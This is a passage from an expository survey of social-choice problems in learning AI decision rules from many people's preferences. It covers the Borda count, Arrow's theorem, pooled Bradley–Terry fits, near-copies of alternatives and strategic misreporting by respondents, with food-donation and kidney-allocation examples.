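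Lee and colleagues tested the rule on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had allocated between March and August 2018. They first removed recipients that couldn't handle the food or weren't open long enough to receive it. This step has to come before the vote, unlike in the car case, because removing losing options can change the Borda winner.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
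| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Gini index (0 is perfectly equal, 100 means one recipient gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing recipients at random would have spread the food still more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, but it wouldn't have favoured poorer areas. The learned rule spread donations, favoured poorer areas and shortened the typical trip. But the test assumed that the chosen organisation would accept every donation and that a volunteer would deliver it. It included only some of the practical constraints that dispatchers had faced, so their worse results may partly reflect constraints that the simulation left out.

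The participants mostly liked the process. They trusted the algorithm more because people in different roles had helped to build it, and one called it "certainly more fair than somebody sitting at a desk". Employees also learned that some of them favoured large organisations and others mid-sized ones, and that volunteers cared less about travel time than they had assumed. One volunteer, however, lost some trust in the charity after seeing that its employees gave little weight to poverty and food access. These reactions come from people who chose to take part and spent hours with the researchers. One donor said he considered the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the people building it, a reason that wouldn't apply to a donor who had never met them.

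It isn't clear whether dispatchers went on to use the system. Lee and colleagues had built it into the charity's existing software, but in 2019 they still described deployment in the field as their next step. In the lecture *Social Choice and AI*, Procaccia (2026), one of the project's researchers, presents the test on past donations and the dispatcher's screen but no results from daily use. *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution*, from the charity's software platform Food Rescue Hero, reports that dispatchers at 412 Food Rescue now use a feature called Suggested Nonprofits, which has helped them send food to newer and underserved organisations. This feature serves the same purpose as the system, but it doesn't necessarily use the stakeholders' models or a vote.

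### Why the Borda count tolerates wrong predictions

The votes in such a system are predictions, and some are wrong. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (2019), Kahng, Lee and colleagues looked for voting rules that would usually give the same result with predicted rankings as with people's true ones.

They assume that each person has a true ranking and that the model predicts a noisy version of it. The probability of predicting a particular ranking is proportional to

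$$\phi^{d}$$

where $d$ is the number of pairs that the prediction puts in the wrong order and $\phi$, between 0 and 1, measures the noise. This is the Mallows model. If $\phi=0.5$, a ranking with one pair reversed is half as likely as the true ranking, and a ranking with two pairs reversed is a quarter as likely. Statisticians normally use the model to describe voters who are all trying to perceive one correct ranking. Here, each voter has a ranking of their own, and the errors belong to the computer.

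Suppose 55% of a large group rank three food pantries $x, y, z$ and the other 45% rank them $y, z, x$. With $\phi=0.5$, the models put two neighbours in a person's ranking in the right order 67% of the time, and that person's first and last choices 76% of the time. The predicted votes then differ from the true ones:

| Comparison | True support | Predicted support |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ over $y$ | 55% | 47% |
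| $x$ over $z$ | 55% | 57% |
| $y$ over $z$ | 100% | 67% |

A rule that follows the majority on every pair would rank the pantries $x, y, z$ using the true votes but $y, x, z$ using the predicted ones. The predicted order is wrong because the models err most on pantries that a person ranks next to each other, and the people who prefer $x$ to $y$ rank them that way. The people who prefer $y$ rank $x$ two places lower, so the models misjudge fewer of them.

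The Borda count already takes those distances into account. With the true rankings, $y$ gets an average of 1.45 points per voter, $x$ gets 1.10 and $z$ gets 0.45. With the predicted rankings, the averages are 1.19, 1.04 and 0.76, so the order stays $y, x, z$.

Kahng and colleagues prove a general version of both results. If two alternatives' average Borda scores are far enough apart, the probability that prediction errors reverse their order falls exponentially as the number of voters grows. Voting rules with pairwise majority consistency, including the Copeland rule, follow the majority on every pair whenever those majorities form a ranking. By contrast with Borda, every such rule can fail even when the true majorities are substantial. For any level of noise in the Mallows model, Kahng and colleagues construct a large electorate in which such a rule will very probably reverse a pair.

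They also simulated 100 voters and 40 alternatives. The Borda count made no mistakes when the noise level $\phi$ was 0.3 or lower. At higher levels it made some, but the error rate fell quickly as the difference in average scores grew.

Kahng and colleagues put the food models' accuracy at about 90%, but it is hard to tell from this how noisy the models are. If that figure applied to adjacent organisations in a person's ranking, $\phi$ would be only 0.11. But most test comparisons probably involve organisations further apart, which are easier to order. If the 90% applied to a person's first and tenth choices, $\phi$ would be about 0.72, and the models would order adjacent organisations correctly only 58% of the time. The top few organisations on a dispatcher's screen could then easily be in the wrong order, even if the Borda count reliably separated them from those far below.

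The food project also has fewer votes to cancel out errors than the simulations had. Three employees hold 46% of the voting power, so independent errors cancel only about as well as they would among 12 people with equal votes.

Resistance to noise doesn't make the Borda count the right rule either. In the example, $y$ wins the Borda count with or without errors, although most people prefer $x$ to $y$, so the dispute between the Borda count and majority voting remains. Kahng and colleagues acknowledge that their two theorems aren't directly comparable, because a large gap in Borda scores isn't the same as a large majority. They chose the Borda count for the food project partly because dispatchers can easily understand it.

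### Choosing between a decision, advice and a tie-break

Freedman and colleagues describe three situations in which it may make sense to leave a moral decision to a computer. There may be no time to ask a person, each decision may be too small to bother anyone with, or the moral question may involve a calculation people can't do. The car fits the first description and the kidney exchange fits the third, since nobody could compare all the possible matchings by hand.

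Food donations fit less well. Each one is small, but a dispatcher has time to look at a list and may know something that isn't in the models' inputs. Food Rescue Hero's *People Over Algorithms* gives the example of a homeless shelter overwhelmed by people coming in from the rain. None of the food project's features would reveal this, so all 23 models could make the same mistake. No voting rule would correct it, but a dispatcher who sees a ranked list can.

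Ranked advice still leaves room for the habits that made the distribution so uneven. Much of the improvement could disappear if dispatchers always pick the most familiar of the 12 organisations, and they add nothing to an automatic decision if they always pick the first. The test on past donations didn't involve dispatchers, so we can't use it to predict which would happen. The charity could find out by recording which suggestions dispatchers reject and why.

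Tie-breaking gives the learned rule less power, but it requires a main goal that people already agree on and that often leaves several options equally good. A kidney exchange meets both conditions because people agree on maximizing transplants, and many matchings can produce the same number. If 412 Food Rescue instead put the shortest drive first, the learned rule would almost never be used, because two distances are rarely equal. The charity could treat all recipients within an extra mile as tied, but somebody would have to choose that margin, and the choice would determine how much the stakeholders' views count.

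Even a rule that only breaks ties can have serious consequences for some people. In the kidney simulations, the total number of transplants hardly changed, but a 70-year-old heavy drinker with type O blood became substantially less likely to get one.

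## When the single score contradicts what people agree on

When people disagree, any rule that ranks alternatives by a single score has to contradict somebody's judgement. Contradicting most people, or all of them, is more troubling, and both can happen even with unlimited data from people whose answers are perfectly consistent.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about rules that turn voters' rankings of three or more alternatives into a collective ranking. He proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

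- The rule produces a ranking for every possible preference profile.
- It satisfies Pareto optimality, so if every voter prefers $a$ to $b$, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of $a$ and $b$ depends only on how each voter orders $a$ and $b$, whatever they think of other alternatives.
- No voter is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

The Borda count breaks the third condition. When Ana, Ben and Chloe ranked four paths, the two paths that had no chance of winning changed the order of the other two. Majority voting on each pair meets the last three conditions but breaks the first, because the majorities can form a cycle. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) describes proofs that treat Arrow's theorem as a generalisation of this problem.

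Arrow's theorem shows that every rule fails for some profiles, but a real population may never produce them. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) discusses one favourable case, in which any set of alternatives can be divided into two groups so that each voter ranks one whole group above the other. For instance, some people might rank all the paths that kill passengers above all the paths that kill pedestrians, others might do the reverse, and each of these groups of paths could be divided again in the same way. With an odd number of such voters, majority voting always produces a ranking and meets Arrow's other conditions.

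The theorem also applies only to rules that use rankings alone. It doesn't apply to averaging people's weights, which uses their scores. If everyone's model scores $a$ above $b$, the averaged model does too. The gap between the averaged scores depends only on people's scores for $a$ and $b$, and nobody is a dictator. But averaging requires the developer to assume that different people's scores are comparable, which is doubtful for someone like Farah, with her weight of −3.

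### Why a pooled fit ranks by Borda score

Pooling everyone's answers and fitting one Bradley–Terry model doesn't look like voting, but it is close to the Borda count. Suppose that people compare every pair equally often, and that the developer gives each alternative a score of its own instead of calculating it from features. Let $q(x,y)$ be the share of people who prefer $x$ to $y$, and count a comparison of $x$ with itself as a tie, so $q(x,x)=1/2$. The fit maximises

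$$\sum_{x,y} q(x,y)\,\log\sigma(r(x)-r(y))$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ the logistic function. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $r(x)$ is zero, which gives

$$\sum_y \sigma(r(x)-r(y))=\sum_y q(x,y)$$

The right-hand side is the average number of Borda points that a voter gives $x$, plus one half for the tie with itself. The left-hand side is $f(r(x))$, where $f(t)=\sum_y\sigma(t-r(y))$ is the same increasing function for every alternative. One alternative therefore scores higher than another exactly when it has more Borda points. Halpern and colleagues give this proof and trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. If some alternatives appear in more comparisons than others, votes for an alternative over the common ones count for more.

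A pooled fit can therefore go against a majority in the same way as the Borda count. Suppose three people rank three food pantries $a, b, c$ and two people rank them $b, c, a$. Pantry $b$ gets 7 Borda points, $a$ gets 6 and $c$ gets 2. With $c$'s score set to 0, the fitted scores are 1.55 for $b$ and 1.24 for $a$, so $b$ wins even though three of the five people prefer $a$ to $b$.

| Comparison | Actual support | Support predicted by the fitted scores |
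|---|---|---|
| $a$ over $b$ | 60% | 42% |
| $a$ over $c$ | 60% | 78% |
| $b$ over $c$ | 100% | 82% |

If $c$ closes, $a$ wins by three votes to two. All five people rank $c$ just below $b$, so $c$ could never have beaten $b$ to the donation. Its only effect is to add five points to $b$'s score and three to $a$'s.

### Near-copies

Options like $c$ can appear unintentionally. Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model tends to produce many wordings of the same answer, and a program that generates survey questions can likewise produce many nearly identical patients or accidents. The scores then depend partly on how many near-copies the program produces.

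This can happen even if people see no difference between the copies. Suppose that 20 people rank three pantries as follows:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 9 | $a, b, d$ |
| 3 | $a, d, b$ |
| 6 | $b, d, a$ |
| 2 | $d, b, a$ |

Pantry $a$ wins the Borda count with 24 points, ahead of $b$ with 23 and $d$ with 13. Adding a pantry so similar to $d$ that people are evenly split between the two makes $b$ the winner. Twelve people prefer $a$ to the new pantry and 15 prefer $b$ to it, which raises $a$ to 36 points and $b$ to 38.

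Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the standard regularised fit has this weakness, and propose to correct it by weighting. An alternative's weight is the share of the space of possible alternatives that lies closer to it than to any other alternative in the data. The fit then multiplies the loss from each comparison by the weights of both alternatives. In the example, $d$ and its copy would each get about half the weight $d$ had alone, so the copy would no longer change the result and $a$ would again win by 24 to 23.

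The guarantee assumes that people's preferences change gradually as alternatives change, so that people are almost evenly split between two almost identical alternatives. That seems reasonable for two wordings of an answer, but less so for kidney patients, since one extra year of life can settle nearly everyone's choice between two otherwise identical patients. In the five-person example, too, everybody prefers $b$ to $c$ however small the difference between them. If $a$ gets half of the weight and $b$ and $c$ get a quarter each, $b$ still leads, with 57.5% average support to $a$'s 55% (again counting each pantry's comparison with itself as a tie).

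The developer must also decide which differences make two alternatives far apart. Someone who thinks sex is morally irrelevant would call two accidents near-copies if they differ only in the victim's sex, but the calculated distance between them depends on how the developer scales each feature. The test by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang used language models as annotators, so it doesn't show how human respondents treat near-copies.

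### Majorities that run in a circle

Sometimes no ranking can match every majority preference. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives the classic example, in which one person ranks the alternatives $a, b, c$ from best to worst, a second ranks them $b, c, a$, and a third ranks them $c, a, b$. Two of the three prefer $a$ to $b$, two prefer $b$ to $c$, and two prefer $c$ to $a$, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent.

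No score can reproduce a cycle, because the score differences around it always add up to zero:

$$(r(a)-r(b))+(r(b)-r(c))+(r(c)-r(a))=0$$

Under Bradley–Terry, a two-to-one majority corresponds to a score difference of $\log 2$, or 0.69. To match all three majorities, the differences would have to add up to 2.08. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses sums like this to measure how far pooled preferences are from any that a single score could represent.

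If the survey covers all three pairs equally, the best fit gives all three alternatives the same score and predicts a tie everywhere. If it covers only $a$ against $b$ and $b$ against $c$, the fitted scores put $a$ first and $c$ last, and they predict that 80% of people prefer $a$ to $c$, when only a third do. A survey that covered only $b$ against $c$ and $c$ against $a$ would put $b$ first. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the general point that the fitted score depends on which comparisons the developer collected. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell that the choice of pairs had determined the winner.

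Another approach is to choose at random. Halpern and colleagues describe maximal lotteries, which set each alternative's probability so that the one drawn has, on average, at least even support against any rival. In the cycle, each alternative gets a probability of one third. An alternative that beats all the others by majority is chosen with certainty. The lottery keeps the disagreement visible, but a hospital would have to defend giving a kidney by lot, and near-copies can still change the probabilities.

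Only some kinds of disagreement can produce cycles. If everyone's score is linear and the alternatives differ in only one feature, people can rank them in only two ways, one the reverse of the other, so no cycle is possible. With more features, linear scores can produce cycles, but not if people's weights are scattered symmetrically around a common average, because the majority then agrees with the averaged model on every pair. Cycles are therefore a greater risk where the public has several distinct camps than where people differ by degree.

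### How a linear score can overrule everyone

When each alternative has its own score, the pooled fit ranks $y$ above $x$ whenever everyone prefers $y$ to $x$. This is because $y$ then also beats every third alternative at least as often as $x$ does, so it has more Borda points. The guarantee no longer holds when the developer calculates scores from features, which is necessary for any system that must judge new cases.

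Take Dana, Eli and Farah again, with their earlier weights for two features: 3 per decade of life gained and 1 per unit of urgency for Dana and Eli, and −1 for urgency alone for Farah. All three always choose the patient with the higher score in their own model, and they answer two questions:

- One patient is a unit more urgent than the other, and they would gain equally many years. Dana and Eli choose the more urgent patient and Farah chooses the other.
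- One patient is a unit more urgent and would also gain a decade more. Dana and Eli choose that patient and Farah again chooses the other.

Both questions split the group two to one. The extra decade seems to have made no difference, so the pooled Bradley–Terry fit gives urgency a weight of 0.69 and life gained a weight of zero. In a new case, patient $x$ is one unit more urgent, but patient $y$ would gain a decade more. Dana and Eli prefer $y$ by 2 points and Farah prefers $y$ by 1, but the pooled score favours $x$.

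Asking about $x$ and $y$ in the survey would help only if that question appeared at least about 6% as often as each of the other two. Otherwise, the fitted score would still favour $x$, even though all three people prefer $y$. Averaging their weights instead gives 1/3 for urgency and 2 for life gained, which correctly favours $y$.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that fitting one linear score can reverse a unanimous preference even when the survey is balanced. They assume that everyone's ranking of the alternatives comes from a linear score, that the developer knows all these rankings, and that every pair counts equally. The result covers essentially every convex loss that a developer would use, so this kind of failure isn't specific to the Bradley–Terry model and can also occur with Thurstone–Mosteller.

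Their example has three alternatives that are far apart and a near-copy of each. A majority and a minority rank the three originals in opposite orders, but both groups prefer one of the copies to its original. The fitted score puts that original above its copy. (As Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note, one weight vector in the published proof is wrong, but a different one makes it work.)

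The same example violates pairwise majority consistency. More than half of the voters share one ranking, so the majority preference on every pair matches that ranking. Another linear score could have produced it, but the fitted score orders some alternatives differently.

### Why disagreement drowns out agreement

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain these failures geometrically. Each comparison has a difference vector, found by subtracting one alternative's features from the other's. On a unanimous comparison, the loss keeps falling as the score difference grows, which favours large weights in that vector's direction. On a disputed comparison, a large score difference raises the loss because it makes the dissenters' answers very improbable. Disputes therefore limit how large the weights can be, so fitting some comparisons better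 can mean fitting others worse.

Comparisons that are common or have long difference vectors have the most influence on the fitted weights. In the kidney example, the score contradicts the unanimous comparison because that comparison is rare. In the proof by Ge and colleagues, the unanimous comparison is as common as any other, but its difference vector is very short because a copy is almost identical to its original. Getting such a pair right barely improves the fit, so the longer, disputed comparisons determine the weights.

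Hollender and Kraiczy prove that using a more flexible score doesn't guarantee that these contradictions go away. A polynomial score of any fixed degree can still reverse a unanimous preference and violate pairwise majority consistency, even with only two features and three voters. A neural network with one hidden layer can also reverse a unanimous preference, for any fixed width of at least two and a suitable limit on its parameters. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks. But the counterexamples grow with the model, from four alternatives for a linear score to 112 for a polynomial of degree ten, so the result leaves open whether flexible scores make such mistakes less often in practice.

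They also show that a linear fit with a suitable convex loss, including Bradley–Terry, can respect every unanimous preference, even on pairs that never appeared in the data. This is guaranteed if the comparisons cover all directions evenly, every difference vector has the same length, and at least two voters have different weight directions.

This is because, with such even data, turning the merged weights towards a voter's own weights always lowers that voter's part of the loss. Suppose the merged weights ranked a pair the opposite way from every voter. Turning them towards that pair's difference vector, without changing their length, could bring them closer to every voter's weights. The total loss would fall, so the original weights can't have been the best fit.

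The developer can make the lengths equal by dividing each difference vector by its length before fitting. Making the directions even is harder. The Moral Machine's dilemmas mostly test a few fixed contrasts, and many of its features are counts of people, which can't vary in every direction. Evenness also depends on units, since measuring life gained in years instead of decades changes every direction that involves it. Pairwise majority consistency can still fail with perfectly even data, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this failure is a defect. If 51% of people have one set of weights and 49% another, pairwise majority consistency requires the rule to adopt the first set entirely, then switch completely to the second when two people in a hundred change sides. Many people would prefer a rule somewhere between the two.

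### Repairs and their costs

If the developer has a good model of each person, averaging the weights is the simplest way to avoid overruling everyone. It doesn't protect majorities, as the example of Farah's weight of −3 showed, and it depends on the individual models being right. Hollender and Kraiczy give an example in which limiting the length of the weight vector makes a model contradict the only person it was fitted to. That person cares mostly about one feature, but the largest difference in the data is in another, so the fitted model puts nearly all of its weight on that one. A strong regularisation penalty can cause the same error, and models of people who have answered only about 14 questions need some regularisation.

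A developer who wants to pool the answers can replace each pair's votes with the majority's answer before fitting. Ge and colleagues prove that a linear score fitted this way satisfies pairwise majority consistency. But a vote of five to nothing then counts the same as a vote of three to two. They also prove that every linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority can reverse a unanimous preference.

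Their own rule keeps track of the unanimous pairs separately and fills the collective ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the alternatives that a linear score could put there without reversing any unanimous preference, and picks the one that wins the most pairwise majority votes. The rule satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. If most voters rank an alternative first, the rule does too, and moving the winner up in someone's ranking never makes it lose.

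This rule needs far more information than a typical survey provides, because the developer must know the majority's choice on every pair and which pairs are unanimous. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating these from samples or from individual models. The rule also ranks only the alternatives it is given. Many sets of weights can produce the same ranking of those alternatives but rank a new patient differently, so the developer needs another criterion for choosing among them. If people's preferences aren't linear in the features, there may be no linear score that respects all the unanimous pairs. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the rule then returns nothing.

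Changing the loss function is closer to ordinary training. *Differential Voting* proposes a loss that moves smoothly from about 0 when the score agrees with an answer to about 1 when it contradicts it. The total loss is then approximately the number of answers that the ranking contradicts. The Kemeny rule, a classical voting method, chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest. For the five people and three pantries, the order $a, b, c$ contradicts four answers and $b, a, c$ contradicts five, so $a$ wins, as the majority wants.

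The loss is no longer convex, so optimization can get stuck on weights that aren't the best. The loss also doesn't restore unanimity for linear scores. *Differential Voting* says that both the Bradley–Terry loss and the Kemeny rule satisfy Pareto optimality, which is correct when every alternative can have any score. But Ge and colleagues show that both can violate it when the ranking has to come from a linear score.

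Every repair that follows majorities loses some advantage of the Borda count. Under these repairs, pantry $a$ wins although two of the five people rank it last. Kahng and colleagues also found that when the votes are predictions, errors lead to the wrong result more easily under rules with pairwise majority consistency than under the Borda count.

### How often it happens

Nasipuri and colleagues start from the fact that a linear score sometimes cannot express what people agree on. Suppose three alternatives have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, and everyone thinks the middle one is best. A linear score always puts one of the ends first. The remedy is to let each alternative's score depart from the formula by an adjustment of its own:

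$$r(c)=\theta\cdot x_c+\varepsilon_c$$

where $x_c$ is the alternative's list of features, $\theta$ the shared weights and $\varepsilon_c$ the adjustment. A computer finds the smallest total adjustment that puts every unanimous pair in the right order, along with every majority pair. If the majorities form cycles, it first drops enough of them to break the cycles, but never a unanimous pair. Unlike the rule by Ge and colleagues, this always has a solution.

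The adjustments exist only for alternatives in the data, so the developer must score new cases with the weights $\theta$ alone, which may get some pairs wrong. A second version of the method therefore also penalises the weights for each pair that they fail to order correctly by a clear margin.

Nasipuri and colleagues tested both versions on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements meant to express a group's common ground. In each of 2,710 elections, five people had ranked four of these statements on a contested topic. The researchers sampled 500 elections at a time and described each statement by 768 numbers computed from its text. The table shows how often the weights alone reversed people's preferences.

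| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed | All pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled linear Bradley–Terry | 2.2% | 22.7% | 17.5% |
| Smallest total adjustment | 0.7% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Same, with a penalty for wrong pairs | 0.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The ordinary pooled fit contradicted all five people on about one unanimous pair in 45, and contradicted the majority on more than one in five of the pairs that divided the group. The 768 features can't explain most of these errors, because other weights on the same features got nearly all of the pairs right. But these counts come from the same pairs used to fit the methods, and the new methods optimize almost exactly what the table measures. Their advantage could be much smaller on statements that nobody has ranked.

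Political statements described by hundreds of numbers are also very different from kidney patients described by four or five. Nobody seems to have published the same count for the kidney, food or Moral Machine data. Strict unanimity must be very rare among more than a million Moral Machine voters, though a pooled score could reverse a preference shared by 95% of them for the same reasons that it can reverse a unanimous one. Unanimous preferences are much more likely on a panel of five doctors or 23 stakeholders, and a member who noticed the rule reversing one would have good reason to distrust the rule.

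## How minorities fare and what exaggeration gains

A rule that never reverses a unanimous preference can still decide nearly every dispute in favour of the larger side. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, study how this happens when a developer averages people's weights. For simplicity, they assume that there are only two groups and that everyone within a group agrees.

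### How many disputes the minority wins

Suppose 70% of people judge kidney patients only by the years of life they would gain, and the other 30% only by urgency. With everyone's weights scaled to length one, the majority's weights are (1, 0) and the minority's are (0, 1). The average is (0.7, 0.3), which points 23° away from the majority's weights and 67° away from the minority's.

If we draw the difference between two patients as an arrow, a group prefers the first patient when the arrow makes an angle of less than 90° with the group's weights. If the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, two sets of weights that are $\varphi$ degrees apart give different answers on $\varphi/180$ of all pairs. The two groups' weights are 90° apart, so the groups disagree on half of all pairs. The averaged weights are 23° from the majority's, so the averaged rule differs from the majority on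 23/180 of all pairs. Because the averaged weights lie between the two groups' weights, the rule differs from the majority only where it matches the minority. The minority therefore wins 23/90 of the disputes, or about 26%.

For a minority that makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population, the angle $\theta$ between the averaged weights and the majority's weights is given by

$$\tan\theta=\frac{\alpha\sin\varphi}{1-\alpha+\alpha\cos\varphi}$$

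and the minority wins $\theta/\varphi$ of the disputes.

| Minority's share of the population | Disputes won at 30° | At 90° | At 150° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.7% | 7.0% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 29.6% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| 45% | 44.9% | 43.7% | 36.4% |

Feffer and colleagues found that the minority always wins less than its share of the population, and that the shortfall grows with the angle. At large angles the two groups' weights mostly cancel, and the remainder favors the majority. The formula also holds with more than two features if the differences between alternatives are equally likely to point in every direction.

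If people answer honestly, a minority wins only slightly less than its proportional share of disputes, unless the groups are close to opposite. When the groups' weights are 60° apart, roughly the average angle between people's weights in the kidney and food data, a 30% minority would win 28% of disputes. That average doesn't rule out a small group that disagrees with nearly everyone. If a majority vote decided each pair instead, a united 30% minority would win no disputes.

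Counting disputes also treats them all as equally important. In the kidney example, the minority wins when its score difference is more than 7/3 times the majority's, so it tends to win the disputes that matter least to the majority. If we instead weight each dispute by the score differences, the minority gets 39% of what is at stake for it, while the majority gives up 8% of its stake. At 150° the minority's figure falls to 11%. These percentages are meaningful only if score differences measure how much people care.

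### What people gain by overstating

Someone who knows how the developer will merge the answers may get an outcome they prefer by answering dishonestly. Dana, Eli and Farah's weights on urgency were 1, 1 and −3, so the average was −1/3 and the healthier patient got the kidney. If dishonest answers raised Dana's fitted weight to 3, the average would be 1/3 and the sicker patient would get it.

Dana can't enter a weight directly, but she can influence it through her answers. When two patients are one unit apart, her honest answers favour the sicker one 84% of the time, which gives her a weight of 1. If she hides her doubts and picks the sicker one 99.9% of the time, her weight becomes 3. If she always picks the sicker one, her weight depends mainly on how strongly the developer penalises large weights. Farah can respond in the same way, and the outcome then depends on which of them hides their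 doubts more thoroughly.

Scaling everyone's weights to length one stops people from gaining influence by reporting larger weights, but they can still misstate the direction of their weights, a case Feffer and colleagues analyse. The table shows what could happen in the 70–30 example if each group coordinates its answers. Each pair of weights lists life gained first and urgency second.

| Situation | Majority's reported weights | Minority's reported weights | Disputes the minority wins |
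|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 26% |
| The minority exaggerates | (1, 0) | (−0.43, 0.90) | 28% |
| The majority responds | (0.92, −0.39) | (−0.43, 0.90) | 0% |
| Neither group can gain by changing its report | (0.90, −0.43) | (0, 1) | 0% |

The minority first pretends that a longer life should count against a patient, which moves the average slightly further towards urgency. The majority then pretends that urgency should count against a patient, and cancels the minority's influence completely. Feffer and colleagues prove that whatever the minority reports, the majority can make the average match its own true weights, because it counts for more in the average. So whenever neither group can gain by changing its report alone (a Nash equilibrium), the majority wins every dispute.

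*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes regret, a measure researchers use when training neural networks to run auctions. A participant's regret is the most they could gain by misreporting while everyone else's reports stay the same. When both groups in the example are honest, the minority's regret is about 2 percentage points of disputes and the majority's is 26. The majority therefore has far more to gain by exaggerating, even though it already wins most disputes.

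In some cases there is no equilibrium. For a 30% minority, this happens when the groups are more than about 155° apart. To cancel the minority's influence, the majority has to lean away from it. When the groups are almost opposite, the minority can then pull the average further in that same direction and approach its own view from the other side. The majority responds, the minority changes sides again, and neither ever settles. (The published theorem says that there is no equilibrium at the exact boundary either, but that is a slip. The minority is indifferent between the two directions there, so it has no reason to leave the equilibrium.)

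Feffer and colleagues also claim that their results don't require group members to coordinate. They argue that if a group could do better, at least one member must be failing to do their best. This doesn't follow, because some changes only help if many people make them together. In a large population, their main conclusion still holds, but for a different reason. If the average pointed anywhere other than the majority's true weights, every majority member would pull it towards their own view, and the smaller minority couldn't hold it in place. The endless switching, however, does require coordination, because a single minority member who tried to pull the average the other way round would only move it slightly further from their own view.

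These results show how much people could gain by exaggerating, but not how often they would try. A visitor to the Moral Machine was one of more than a million and had no way to know what the average was. In the food project, by contrast, each of the charity's three employees had about 15 votes out of 100. Anyone who judges a language model's responses and cares how the model will behave also has an incentive to exaggerate. An and Du list strategic manipulation among the field's open problems. They also warn that estimates of regret can be too low, because a computer has to search for the lie that gains the most and may not find it.

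### Ways of merging that resist exaggeration

When there is only one feature, the developer can use the median of people's weights. The median for Dana, Eli and Farah is 1, and it stays 1 even if Farah's weight becomes −30.

With several features, the developer can take the median of each weight separately. Feffer and colleagues cite a proof that nobody can gain by misreporting under this method. The proof holds for people who want each weight to be close to their own, but a linear rule's decisions depend only on the ratios between weights. Suppose three people's weights on life gained and urgency are (2, 2), (0, 3) and (1, 0). The medians are 1 and 2, so urgency counts double. The first person wants the features to count equally, and can get this by reporting (2, 1), which makes both medians 1.

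Medians don't help minorities either. In the two-group example, more than half the people report exactly the same weights, so the medians are the majority's weights and the minority loses every dispute even if everyone is honest. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's weights, has the same problem and doesn't rule out gains from misreporting.

A Borda vote doesn't prevent exaggeration either. When Ana, Ben and Chloe ranked four paths, $b$ beat Ana's favourite, $a$, by 7 points to 6. If Ana had ranked $b$ last instead of second, $b$ would have had only 5 points and $a$ would have won. Exaggerating this way is harder when the votes come from fitted models, because Ana has to make her comparisons before she knows which cases will arise.

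The developer can remove the incentive to lie by drawing one person at random for each case and following that person's model. People's answers then matter only when they are drawn, and in that case honest answers serve them best. A 30% minority wins 30% of disputes on average. (If the developer draws one person for all future cases, the minority instead has a 30% chance of winning every dispute and a 70% chance of winning none.)

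The method has never been popular. Allan Gibbard, who studied it in the 1970s, called such methods "unattractive" because they leave too much to chance. Feffer and colleagues also report the objection that one person's view shouldn't settle a major social decision. People may trust a randomly chosen colleague more than a stranger chosen the same way, so the method might suit a panel of doctors better than a national poll.

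### What comparisons hide about strength of feeling

Methods that ignore the size of people's weights resist one kind of exaggeration, but they also ignore real differences in how much people care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much harm this can do in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They assume that each alternative gives each person a utility between 0 and 1, and that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. An alternative's score is its utility multiplied by $\beta$, which measures how reliably choices follow utilities. Someone who gets a utility of 1 from one alternative and 0 from the other picks the first 73% of the time if $\beta=1$ and 99.3% if $\beta=5$.

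Suppose that $\beta=5$ and that 70% of people mildly favour giving a kidney to the sicker of two patients (utility 0.2), while the other 30% strongly favour giving it to the healthier patient (utility 1). Each group gets zero utility from the other choice. The majority picks the sicker patient 73% of the time and the minority almost never does, so 51.4% of all answers favour the sicker patient. But choosing that patient gives an average utility of 0.14, compared with 0.30 for the healthier one.

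A developer who sees only the 51.4% can't detect the mistake, because the figure would be the same if everyone favoured the sicker patient by a utility difference of 0.011. In that case, choosing the sicker patient would be right.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person answers one comparison, no method can guarantee a loss smaller than the factor

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

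This factor, called distortion, is the average utility of the best alternative divided by that of the method's choice, in the worst case. It is about 1.08 for $\beta=1$ and 2.5 for $\beta=5$. With enough data, maximal lotteries achieve this factor. (They choose at random, in such a way that the alternative drawn has, on average, at least even support against any rival.)

A developer could do better by asking each person the same question many times. If $\beta$ is the same for everyone, the developer could infer that someone who nearly always gives the same answer cares more than someone who wavers. Dana could defeat this approach by hiding her doubts. Asking more questions also isn't enough if the developer only adds up the answers. For Borda and maximal lotteries, among other rules, the worst-case loss is no smaller when each person answers several comparisons.

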